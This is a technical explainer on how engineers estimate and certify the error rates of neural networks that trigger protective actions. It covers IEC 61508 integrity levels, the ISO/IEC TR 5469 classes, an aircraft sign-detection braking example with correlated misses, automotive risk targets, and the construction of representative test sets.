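# How often a neural network's autonomous safety decisions are correct: methods of assessment and their place in certification

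## What an autonomous safety decision is and what makes it correct

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists reactor shutdown systems, train brakes, ventilators and collision avoidance in cars as examples. Many of these systems have automatic protection that acts only when something dangerous happens. For decades, the decision to act followed simple rules that one engineer wrote down and another could check, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit.

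In some newer designs the decision comes from a trained neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples, so nobody writes the rule down. An autonomous safety decision is an output of such a network that triggers or withholds a protective action without a person confirming it. Anyone who wants to install such a network has to estimate how often its decisions are right and then persuade an independent assessor to accept the estimate.

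### From camera to brake

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. An aircraft that rolls past a No Entry sign may end up on a one-way taxiway or a road for vehicles, and the system is meant to stop it before that happens.

A forward-facing camera on the aircraft sends video to a pre-processing step, which converts it into images of the same type as those the network was trained on. For each image, the network outputs whether it detected a sign. Post-processing software counts the detections in a run of twelve outputs and confirms that a sign is there if the count reaches a set threshold, regardless of their order. The confirmation goes to a braking controller, which can alert the cockpit or signal the brakes. If it signals the brakes, the aircraft reaches the safe state by stopping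 short of the restricted area.

At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, about 15.4 metres a second, the aircraft travels about 46 metres in the three seconds that Pai allows for a pilot to react, and about another 20 metres while it brakes. The greatest distance at which the system must detect a sign is 85 metres, so about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for the twelve images.

The decision here is the confirmed detection, not the output for any one image. The network can miss the sign in several of the twelve images and the aircraft can still brake when it should, so the error rate per image differs from the error rate per decision. Pai analyses the alert but not the braking signal, because in this design the pilot watching for signs is the main protection and the alert is a backup for a distracted crew. Both outputs are autonomous safety decisions, since nobody confirms them before they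 take effect. The braking signal is the more demanding case because no pilot has to respond to it.

### Safety functions and how they fail

Stopping the aircraft at the sign is a safety function, meaning that it brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. The term comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. Aviation has its own rules, but the concept still applies. Because each safety function addresses a particular hazard, stopping the aircraft for a vehicle crossing ahead would be a second safety function, with its own requirement and evidence, even if it used the same camera.

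Hardware fails at random times, but engineers can measure the rate at which a large population of valves or transmitters fails. A worked example in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) uses such rates to calculate the probability that a function protecting a process plant from excess pressure will fail when needed. The function uses three pressure transmitters, some programmable logic and two shut-off valves. Each valve assembly develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate of 2.1 per million hours, and staff test it once a year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so a single valve would be out of action about 0.9% of the time (2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour × 4,380 hours). With two valves, either of which can shut the line, the whole function fails on about one demand in 777. Under less generous assumptions about causes that disable several parts at once and about how much the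 yearly test reveals, the same hardware fails on one demand in 295.

That calculation leaves out mistakes in the logic. If a programmer typed in the wrong pressure limit, every copy of the system will do the wrong thing at that pressure, every time. This is a systematic failure, which has a fixed cause in the design and recurs under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. The standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It still lets a manufacturer claim the numerical target for a safety function if it has met all of the standard's requirements, so following the required process takes the place of measuring these failures.

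Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a compendium for engineering students in Norway, recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists doubted that anyone should trust them with safety. Unlike relays, which were easy to understand, software was opaque and could contain a fault that went unnoticed for years. The industry responded in 1998 with the first edition of IEC 61508, which relied heavily on strict rules for writing and checking programs. For instance, engineers who program ABB's safety controller in its text language may not use loops in a safety function.

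In certification, an independent body examines a product and the evidence behind it, then attests in writing that the product meets a standard. For IEC 61508, that body is usually a private company. Lundteigen names Exida and the TÜV firms, one of which certified the ABB controller.

A trained network's wrong answers are also systematic failures, because its parameters are fixed and the same image always yields the same output. The computer that runs it can still fail at random, and the established probability calculations cover that. For systematic failures, which matter most in a network, the standard has only ever required that a process be followed, and that process relies on rules written by one person that another can read.

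### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 1 is the least strict. Each level sets a range for the permitted probability or rate of failure, depending on how often the equipment needs the function. If a demand arises less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when the equipment needs it. If demands arise once a year or more, or if the function runs continuously as part of normal operation, the measure is the average rate of dangerous failures per hour.

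| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In Lundteigen's example, a function with a failure probability of 0.005 is in the SIL 2 band and may fail on no more than one demand in 200. If the demand comes once a year, the function cuts the accident rate from one a year to one in 200 years. The lowest values in the table, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, are also the lowest failure figures that IEC allows anyone to claim for a single system. Some industries regard SIL 4 as unrealistic and exclude it, while many railway signalling functions meet it.

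The choice of column matters for any function that uses a camera. Pai assumes an average of two No Entry signs per four-hour flight. That is far more than one demand a year, so under IEC 61508 the braking function would belong in the per-hour column. A detector that stops a factory machine when a person approaches would usually belong there too.

A SIL also sets how carefully engineers must work. Lundteigen points out that a failure probability doesn't help an engineer choose a programming language; the SIL provides that guidance. The standard highly recommends using computer-aided checks of the language features that cause most errors when the software is SIL 3 or SIL 4, but not when it is SIL 1 or SIL 2. With conventional software, the SIL is used almost entirely to set how much care is required, and specialists still dispute whether software should have its own failure probability.

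### Where a deciding network falls in TR 5469

Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still the current edition, as not permitting artificial intelligence. The standard requires software to have a correct specification, be free of design faults and be simple enough to understand. A trained network largely fails to meet these requirements, and its specification is implicit in the training data.

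ISO and IEC addressed the gap in 2024 with a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example of a two-axis classification scheme.

One axis, the usage level, describes what the AI does. Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system itself. In A1 the AI can make the system's decisions automatically; in A2 it cannot, and might only run diagnostics. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing the system, with the same split into B1 and B2. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often demands are placed on it. At level D the AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Every autonomous safety decision is an A1 case, including the braking network's.

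The other axis is the technology class, and it records how far known engineering methods can deal with the AI.

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula with parameters that an engineer set by hand would qualify.
- Class II: existing standards do not fully cover it, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up the difference.
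- Class III: existing standards do not cover it, and no known methods make up the difference.

Parts of one product can fall into different classes. The code libraries that execute a network can be Class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

TR 5469 specifies an "appropriate set of requirements" for Class II at level A1. According to a note, this set comes from applying the risk reduction concepts of existing standards together with the report's own survey of verification methods, safeguards and development processes. The entry neither lists the requirements nor gives a failure rate. Its wording is the same at every level from A1 down to C, although the extra methods work better in some uses than in others, according to the report. The entry for Class III states that no properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently were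 known at the time of publication.

So for a network that decides by itself, the main question is whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. The answer depends on what methods exist, so it can change. A convincing way to bound a network's error rate would be a reason to move that network from Class III to Class II.

The 2025 draft of the new IEC 61508 adopts the classes. It applies to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with a further specification, TS 22440. It does not cover Class III algorithms, though the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs them. Voting on the later text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. TS 22440 was at an earlier stage that spring, when the committee vote on the draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional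 safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April.

For levels A1 to C, the scheme also requires all learning to take place during development. A network that kept learning in service would come to differ from the version that engineers tested. A network frozen after development is a fixed mathematical function, so its correctness can be defined exactly.

### When a decision is correct

Let X be the set of all inputs the model can receive and Y the set of its possible outputs. The trained model is a function f that assigns an output in Y to every input in X. Let g be the function that assigns to every input the output that the safety requirement calls for. In Pai's terms the model's response to an input x is correct when it is the required response, that is, when

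f(x) = g(x).

A perfect model would satisfy this for every x in X, but nobody expects a model to be perfect. Nobody can write g down in full either. If they could, they would install g instead of a network.

Inputs do not all turn up equally often. Write P(x) for the probability that the next input is x. The failure probability of the model is then

P(failure) = Σ P(x) · w(x), summed over all x in X,

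where w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. In words: add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong.

Each part of the formula corresponds to something engineers have to supply. The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system has to work, determines which inputs belong to X. The operational profile gives P(x), the probability that each kind of input occurs in real use, and engineers build it from knowledge of the site and its traffic. The test oracle, often a person who labels images, provides the right answer for each test case and so stands in for g.

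Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the braking system could only ever receive four inputs.

| Input | Probability | Required output | Network's output | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty taxiway | 0.90 | no brake | no brake | 0 |
| No Entry sign, clear light | 0.07 | brake | brake | 0 |
| No Entry sign, low sun behind it | 0.01 | brake | no brake | 1 |
| Round red logo on a parked truck | 0.02 | no brake | brake | 1 |

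The failure probability is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. This 3% comes entirely from uncertainty about which of the four inputs arrives next. The network itself is deterministic, so it fails every time it is shown the sign against the low sun and never fails on the sign in clear light. TR 5469 notes that the outputs of AI models can seem probabilistic even though the models are often deterministic. It also calls the use of such statistical reasoning for AI relatively novel in functional safety, where engineers have mostly kept it for random hardware faults and for software with a long record in use.

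The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings. If the same aircraft moves to an airport where half the signs face a low sun, so that the two sign inputs have a probability of 0.04 each, the failure probability doubles to 0.06 even though the network has not changed. A worn valve's failure probability does not depend on its surroundings in quite this way. The errors also come in clusters. A crew that taxis west every evening may meet the low-sun image day after day, and so may see a failure rate well above the 3% average.

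Real input sets are too large to sum over every input. For example, the number of possible greyscale images of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 2.4 million digits. Engineers can only sample from such a set or reason about regions of it, so they obtain an estimate of the sum or a bound on it.

The definition also assumes that the image x determines the required output g(x). If mud covers the lens, a taxiway with a sign and one without produce the same dark image, but only one of them requires braking. Whether a decision is correct depends on the actual situation, and the image is only evidence of that situation. Pai assumes a working, calibrated and firmly mounted camera that reproduces the scene faithfully, which is reasonable for an analysis of the network. An estimate for the whole safety function must also account for the occasions when the camera does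 not meet these conditions.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

The four-input table contains two different kinds of error. With the sun behind the sign, the network fails to trigger the brake when the aircraft needs it, which is a missed hazard, or false negative. With the truck, it triggers the brake unnecessarily, which is a false alarm, or false positive. The sum of 0.03 does not distinguish between them.

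The probability of failure on demand is the probability that the network misses a hazard when the function is needed. In the example, a sign is present with probability 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08, and is present but missed with probability 0.01. The probability of failure on demand is therefore 0.01 / 0.08, or 12.5%, which is about four times the overall error rate and too high even for SIL 1.

The gap widens as hazards become rarer. Suppose engineers record 10,000 decisions, and a hazard was present in 100 of them.

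| | Network triggers | Network withholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 50 | 50 (missed hazards) | 100 |
| No hazard | 50 (false alarms) | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The network was right 50 + 9,850 = 9,900 times, an accuracy of 99%, but it missed half of the hazards. A device that never braked would also score 99%, since it would be right in all 9,900 cases without a hazard and wrong in the other 100. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure of safety when hazards are rare, as they are in most protective systems.

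False alarms need a separate figure because they can also cause harm. An aircraft that brakes hard for a parked truck may injure someone in the cabin, and a crew that hears too many false alerts will start to ignore them. The safety assessment that Pai draws on gives loss and malfunction of the alert the same severity and limit, 10⁻³ per flight hour, and a false alert would count as a malfunction.

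Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the braking system, the obvious way to do this is to adjust the confirmation threshold. If the system brakes after a detection in only one of twelve images, a single misread logo can stop the aircraft. Requiring a detection in all twelve makes that less likely, but then one blurred image would let the aircraft roll past the sign.

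## From a system safety target to a permitted error rate for the model

Choosing a confirmation threshold means deciding how many missed hazards to tolerate. To set that number, engineers start from the harm an accident would do, decide how often that harm may occur, and divide this allowance among the parts of the system, including the network.

### From the hazard to a tolerable rate

A hazard analysis lists the ways each function can fail and the effects of each failure. In civil aviation, analysts grade a failure by its worst credible effect, and the grade determines how often the failure may occur. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) carried out this analysis in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* for the braking system that Pai later adapted. They graded loss and malfunction of the cockpit alert as minor, which means a slight loss of safety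 margin, some discomfort for passengers or a little more work for the crew. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit for that grade at one failure in 1,000 flight hours.

The grade depends on who else could prevent the accident. In this example, a pilot is already looking for the sign. The requirements get stricter as the pilot's role shrinks. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) covers three versions of a network that reads airport signs. Each falls under a design assurance level, which prescribes how rigorously engineers must develop a part, with A the strictest. The version that only shows signs to the pilots falls under level D, a more autonomous version under C, and one that feeds an automatic controller under B or A, depending on the aircraft. A braking signal that acts without the pilot could well get a stricter grade than the alert, which would lower every figure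 in the derivation.

### Dividing the rate with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching out below, joined by logic gates. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, so small probabilities add up. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Suppose an alert depends on two parts and each fails on one flight in 2,000. If either failure disables the alert, it fails on about one flight in 1,000. If both parts must fail to disable it, it fails on one flight in 4 million. Engineers can work up the tree to check a design against its limit, or down the tree to give each part its own limit.

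Aviation practice includes only hardware failures in this calculation. It assigns software no failure probability because the guidelines rely on rigorous development instead. Pai adds the network's wrong answers as a basic event alongside the hardware failures, but still leaves out programming errors in the conventional software. He justifies the addition with the definition of failure probability as a sum over inputs.

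The braking system has a single channel, in which the camera, the network, the confirmation software, the controller and the cockpit warning system operate in series. A failure in any one of them can prevent the alert, so their failure probabilities must add up to no more than the limit at the top of the tree.

One failure in 1,000 hours comes to 4 in 1,000 flights of four hours each. The component that contains the network gets a tenth of that, 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average and could miss either, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. He states this as a limit per taxi operation, but the halving only makes sense for a limit per sign, and his calculation covers one sign at a time.

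### From one sign to one image

The network gives twelve answers, one per image, as the aircraft approaches a sign. In the version Pai chooses, the software confirms the sign if at least six of the answers are detections, so confirmation fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and suppose for now that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. One particular arrangement of i misses and 12 − i detections then has the probability pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. There are C(12, i) such arrangements, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. Adding up all the arrangements with too many misses gives

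P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12.

This is the upper tail of a binomial distribution. At p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The term for eight misses adds 0.3 in 100,000, and the remaining terms add almost nothing. The system would therefore fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the safety target allows.

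The result climbs steeply with p. It reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p ≈ 0.124, so that is the highest miss rate per image that this design can tolerate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to keep a margin. He then turns it into a test criterion, under which the network may miss the sign in at most 10% of the sign images in a representative test set. (The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 also enters his calculation of the test set's size, about 26,400 independent images.)

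The limit depends strongly on the threshold. By the same formula, requiring seven detections would lower the highest tolerable miss rate to about 0.08, and requiring five would raise it to about 0.17.

A detector that misses one image in ten can still meet a target of 2 in 10,000, but only because of the vote among the twelve images.

### When the images fail together

The vote helps only to the extent that the network's errors on different images are independent. The aircraft moves about 1.6 metres between images, while the sign is 66 to 85 metres away. The light, the viewing angle and any dirt on the sign hardly change over that stretch. The network keeps no memory of earlier images, so it will tend to give similar answers to similar images. Standard tracking software for vehicles also assumes independence between time steps, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector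 Failures* (2019) states that detections at nearby steps are highly correlated.

In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in either all twelve images or none. If it misses all twelve on one approach in ten, its miss rate per image is still 0.1 and it passes the test criterion. But the system fails to confirm one sign in ten, about 2,000 times the rate for independent misses.

An intermediate case is more plausible. Suppose the twelve images form four runs of three, and the network either detects or misses each run as a whole. Missing two runs leaves six detections, which is just enough, so confirmation fails when the network misses three or four runs. The probability of failure is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037, or 18 times the limit.

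Even rare clustering of misses can push the failure probability over the limit. Suppose misses are independent on 99 approaches in 100, and on the remaining one the network gives the same answer to all twelve images. The failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00005, or about 1 in 1,000, which is five times the limit. Only 1.5 such approaches in 1,000 would use up the whole margin that the requirement of 0.1 provides.

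| How the misses fall (10% of images in every case) | Signs not confirmed | Relative to the limit of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 in 100,000 | a quarter |
| All twelve together on 1 approach in 100, otherwise independently | 1.05 in 1,000 | 5 times |
| In pairs | 1.3 in 1,000 | 6 times |
| In runs of three | 3.7 in 1,000 | 18 times |
| All twelve together | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

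A small enough p is safe under any correlation between misses. The network misses 12p images per sign on average, and each failed confirmation involves at least seven misses, so the failure probability can't exceed 12p/7. To keep that bound below 2 in 10,000, p would have to be at most about 0.00012. Assuming independence therefore raises the permitted miss rate by a factor of about a thousand.

Driving simulations also suggest that consecutive missed detections matter more than the average detection rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle and sometimes failed to detect it. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect.

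One response is to write the requirement in terms of runs of consecutive errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario in which the tracking software drops a stopped car ahead after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) gives a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence from the error rates of single frames. The formula may differ between operating conditions because errors can cluster differently. For robots that rely on a vision-language model, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside part of the risk allowance for surroundings where the model cannot detect hazards safely, and makes the remaining calculation more pessimistic to allow for correlation over time.

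### Whether random misses are a safe assumption

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so the binomial model's independence condition is not met, but he defends the model as a way of setting requirements. He argues that a deterministic network is at best always right and at worst always wrong, and that random behaviour falls somewhere in between. He concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour represent a tolerable worst case, and that any network verified to meet them will also meet the safety target.

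Both random behaviour and behaviour that is worse than random lie between those extremes. All the clustered cases in the table satisfy the limit of 0.1 per image but violate the safety target. With a miss rate this far below the rejection threshold, independence is a favourable assumption, because a failure then requires seven independent misses.

Part of the argument still holds, because the limit per image is only one of Pai's ten requirements. Another directly limits the signs that the system fails to confirm to fewer than 2 in 10,000. A network that meets this requirement meets the target no matter how its misses cluster, so the proof does not need the limit per image. That limit still helps the people who train the network, since they can check it long before the rest of the system exists.

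Pai rules out using the binomial model for verification. He derived the requirements as if the data were independent, but he states that engineers must verify the component with data that are not. In practice, this means testing on whole approaches to a sign, with the twelve images from each approach producing one result. An evaluation that shuffles images from many airports and counts the misses could not distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

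### What changed from the earlier analysis

Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a looser requirement. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and treated a sign as confirmed after five detections. They used the Poisson distribution, an approximation that suits counts of rare events, but acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Pai considers the justification for these choices weak.

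Putting their two numbers into the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000 per sign. That is twice Pai's limit and equals the component's share before it is halved for two signs. With a threshold of five, meeting a limit of 2 in 10,000 would require a miss rate of about 0.17 or less. These calculations still assume that misses are independent. Using the binomial formula removes an approximation error but does not account for clustering, which can change the result far more.

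Pai also corrects the fault tree's logic by classing missing alerts and false alerts as two forms of malfunction. Dmitriev and colleagues had counted only a false alert as a malfunction and had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. But an alert can also be missing because the network failed to detect the sign, even when the braking system and the cockpit warning system are working normally.

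He also moves the confirmation software from the braking controller into the same component as the network, so that one limit covers both the network and the vote. He keeps the earlier numerical budgets so that the two analyses can be compared.

### False alarms, robustness and other omissions

The limit of 2 in 10,000 covers every malfunction of sign detection, including false alarms. Pai allocates all of it to missed signs because he assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Allocating half of it to false alarms would lower the highest tolerable miss rate from 0.124 to about 0.111, so the requirement of 0.1 would still be strict enough.

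Setting a limit on false detections would be harder. The vote filters out scattered false detections but gives little protection against a persistent one. For example, a round logo on a parked truck can stay in view for all twelve images, and a network that mistakes it once may well mistake it every time. Pai concedes that his requirements are too optimistic until he adds false detections and misclassifications.

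Robustness, meaning how well the network copes with disturbed or abnormal inputs, is also missing. Pai proposes to count robustness failures within the same overall error limit and reserve part of the 0.124 for them, but leaves the method to future work. He also assumes that the video signal reaches the network uncorrupted and in the right order, and that pre-processing adds nothing misleading to the images.

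The derivation also treats p as constant, which holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same.

### How engineers set targets for road vehicles

Road vehicles have no equivalent of aviation's table of severities and permitted rates for this kind of error. The relevant standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by poor performance in a system where nothing has broken. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the standard offers several ways to justify an acceptable risk, including accident statistics, comparison with established systems and an assessment of whether further risk reduction is feasible.

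*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses human drivers as its benchmark. In 2019, there were 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average speed of 100 kilometres an hour, that is about one accident in 130,000 hours. From drone recordings of traffic, the paper estimates that a car spends about 20% of its time in situations where failing to detect the vehicle ahead would cause a collision. The car may therefore make at most 5 dangerous misses in 100,000 hours if it is to have no more than one accident in that time, which is roughly the human rate.

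Oboril and colleagues tried their model on an academic detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector made three dangerous misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate error and calculated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three errors would have given one every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model gives the same error rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for a hundred misses lasting five frames each, although the danger is very different.

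A framework from BMW avoids this by counting encounters. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind the company's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. Their published numbers are illustrative. They begin with 10 deaths in a billion hours of human driving, and require the automated car to do better by a safety factor. One scenario, in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, gets an allowance of one death in a billion hours. They then write

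deaths per hour = encounters per hour × P(car fails to react) × P(collision) × P(death),

where each probability assumes that the preceding events have happened. The car meets such a vehicle once in 50 hours. A collision is certain if the car does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. Solving for the unknown gives

P(car fails to react) = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The car may fail on 5 encounters in 10 million, a limit 400 times stricter than Pai's limit per sign. Much of the difference comes from the severity of the outcome and the absence of an attentive driver. Demonstrating such a low probability directly would take about 2 million trials without a failure, which Werling and colleagues consider infeasible on the road or on a test track. They therefore divide the task among a camera, a radar and a lidar. Each channel has a higher failure probability, which engineers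 can estimate from far less data.

The measurement for each channel is the distance at which it has located the obstacle accurately enough. A run of missed frames shortens that distance, so the measurement already accounts for correlation between frames. It also counts late detection as a partial success, since braking late may still reduce the impact speed. The derivation still depends on how well the engineers know the other factors. If the car encountered a blocked lane once in 5 hours instead of once in 50, the permitted failure probability would be ten times smaller.

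The target can also vary with distance. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on US accident rates, among distance bands. The resulting limits are about 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour for vehicles within 25 metres and about 1.6 × 10⁻³ per hour for those at 175 to 200 metres. The paper's verification is less convincing because it compares a share of frames with a rate per hour. An algorithm was judged to meet the limit for 25 to 50 metres, 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, because it missed 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of frames. The measured number is also larger than the limit.

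Other published limits are not derived from an accident rate. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) allows a detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 in 5 frames. The limit permits some misses because the computer in the car might be too slow to find every object in every frame, and because the next component ignores changes that last only one frame.

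If the rule applies to every run of five successive frames, it rules out two misses in a row, and the filter can work as intended. If it applies only on average, it is much weaker. With independent misses in 20% of frames and 30 frames a second, two successive frames would both be misses about 1.2 times a second. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, limits misses to 7% within 50 metres and false positives to 0.1% per image within 80 metres. It adapted these requirements from earlier papers, including the one by Gauerhof and colleagues, rather than deriving them from a tolerable number of injuries.

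Guidance specific to AI has not closed this gap. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, recommends as a basis for AI safety requirements, including the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space and weaknesses found in operation. Werling and colleagues object that the specification assumes somebody has already converted the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. They say the existing standards do not explain how to make this conversion for cars that drive without a driver supervising them.

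## Building a test set that represents real operation

To check a network against its permitted error rate, engineers run it on test cases and count the mistakes. The result depends on which cases they chose. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs. One tester collects 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. A second tester collects 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so on photographs taken at random there the accuracy would be

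(3/7) × 85% + (4/7) × 95% = 90.7%.

Both testers counted correctly, but neither used the operational profile, which here is just the ratio of dogs to cats. If an error rate is reported without a profile, readers can infer little from it about the errors to expect in use.

### Reweighting a test set

The testers can repair their results without taking new photographs. Each test case gets a weight:

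weight = share of its class in real operation / share of its class in the test set.

| | Weight of each dog | Weight of each cat | Dogs right | Cats right | Weighted number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 4.29 | 0.635 | 85 | 855 | 907 of 1,000 |
| Second tester | 0.476 | 5.71 | 765 | 95 | 907 of 1,000 |

Both testers now get 90.7%, but the corrected figures are less precise than they look. The first tester's result depends heavily on only 100 dogs, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a sample of 1,000 in the right proportions. Wiesbrock notes that reweighting also requires recalculating the statistical significance.

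Reweighting also can't correct for a class that is missing from the test set, because there are no results to weight. And it assumes that the tester's dogs resemble Germany's dogs. If the first tester photographed 100 poodles, the weights correct the proportion of dogs but not the choice of breed.

For a safety function, the profile has to match the error that engineers want to measure. To estimate the probability of failure on demand, they need the mix of conditions when the hazard is present. There might be fog during 2% of a train's operating hours but on 10% of the occasions when somebody is on the track, for instance if people misjudge approaching trains in fog. A test set for measuring missed hazards should then have fog in 10% of its cases.

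Even with the right profile, an average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of people. Wiesbrock gives a hypothetical example of a detector that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 2 in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, which roughly meets the limit, although the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately and drawing a test sample for each from the profile restricted to that group.

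### Constructing a profile for a railway

Wiesbrock could look up the number of dogs, but nobody can look up the profile of a railway line. His report therefore proposes a method for constructing one and demonstrates it on automatic train operation, where a network monitors the track for obstacles. The method starts from an ontology, a formal list of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. He adds probabilities and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

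Engineers begin by listing the entities and conditions found in operation. For the railway, these include the track, signals, crossing roads, stations, forests, vehicles and the weather. A track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Weather covers rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. Wiesbrock adds season, time of day and temperature because they explain why some weather conditions tend to occur together. Engineers divide every continuous quantity into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Choosing one class for each property produces an abstract test case.

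The classes should be fine enough that the network is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, and advises them to make the classes as fine as practical.

Next, each class gets a frequency, at first without regard to the other classes. Each season has a probability of 0.25. Wind speeds in Germany follow a known statistical distribution, so a program can calculate how often the wind is strong. In the example, urban lines have a probability of 0.1 and freight lines 0.4.

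Engineers then describe the dependencies. Some are logical, such as the fact that it doesn't snow when the temperature is warm or hot. Others are tendencies. The temperature roughly follows a curve over the day, and high-speed lines tend to have longer and straighter sections than urban ones. Engineers state the curve or rule and how closely real conditions match it.

From these ingredients a program computes the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and the temperature is cold 30% of the time. If the two were independent, 3.5% of the test cases would show snow in warm weather, and only 1.5% would show snow in the cold. The rule against warm snow leaves a single solution that keeps both frequencies:

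| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

With more classes, many joint distributions fit the given totals. For temperature T and time of day t, the program picks the one that minimises

Σ p(T, t) · |T − F(t)|, summed over all T and t,

where F(t) is the temperature that the curve predicts at time t. In words, it puts the probability as close to the curve as the known frequencies allow. (Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem.) A noise setting can then spread the probability around the curve while keeping the totals.

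The usual alternative is to write conditional probabilities by hand. With four seasons and four times of day, temperature alone would need 16 distributions. Somebody would have to revise them whenever a class changed, whereas in Wiesbrock's method the program recalculates them.

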